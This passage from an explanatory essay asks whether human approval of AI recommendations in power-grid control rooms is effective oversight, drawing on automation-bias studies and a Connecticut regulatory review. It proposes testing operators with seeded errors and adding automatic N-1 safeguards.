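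Connecticut may conduct a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned its utility regulator for one. They want details of each system, including the level of human oversight. A utility could answer that a person approves every action, but that would not show whether the approval is effective.

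### Is a human in the loop enough?

Companies often answer worries about AI advice by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The best argument for this safeguard is that operators have information the software lacks. At TenneT, for example, an operator noticed the overload that the forecast had missed. Operators also object to some switching plans for practical reasons missing from the optimiser's inputs.

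Some research also supports more confidence in professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies reporting automation bias often used online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies that found no such bias tested domain experts on work like their own, and three other studies that did the same found much weaker evidence of bias. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to review the AI's advice explains much of the bias seen elsewhere.

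Still, a study that finds no bias may have been too small to detect it. Expertise does not reliably protect against bias either. The radiologists in the lung-lesion experiment were also experts, yet they accepted more than 40% of the AI's wrong predictions.

The main objection is that a duty to oversee does not give anyone the ability to detect errors. An operator can stop a bad action only if the evidence is available, there is time to examine it, and the operator recognises what it means. Suppose the evidence is on the screen for 80% of a tool's errors, the operator has time to examine it in half of those cases, and recognises the problem in 60% of the cases examined. The operator would then stop 24% of the errors (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). Formal responsibility does not directly change any of these numbers, and in the job-applicant experiment a reminder of responsibility had no reliable effect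 on checking.

Many of the students in the life-support study followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had been trained, had access to every relevant reading and were free to reject the diagnosis. Those conditions are nearly everything a legal duty could require.

Human oversight can also introduce errors. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that when an AI system is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone. People override correct advice partly because they feel they should contribute something, and legal responsibility may strengthen that feeling. Its examples come from fields such as medicine and baggage screening. In a control room, rejecting some correct advice may be acceptable, but only if the operator also stops the dangerous actions.

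In-Mind does not recommend removing the person, and there is little reason to do so in energy. A company can put wrong recommendations into simulator exercises and count how many its operators catch. For the errors they miss, the company needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on their attention, such as software that blocks any switching action that fails an N-1 check until a second operator has examined it. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and a count of caught errors would be the most direct evidence that they can.
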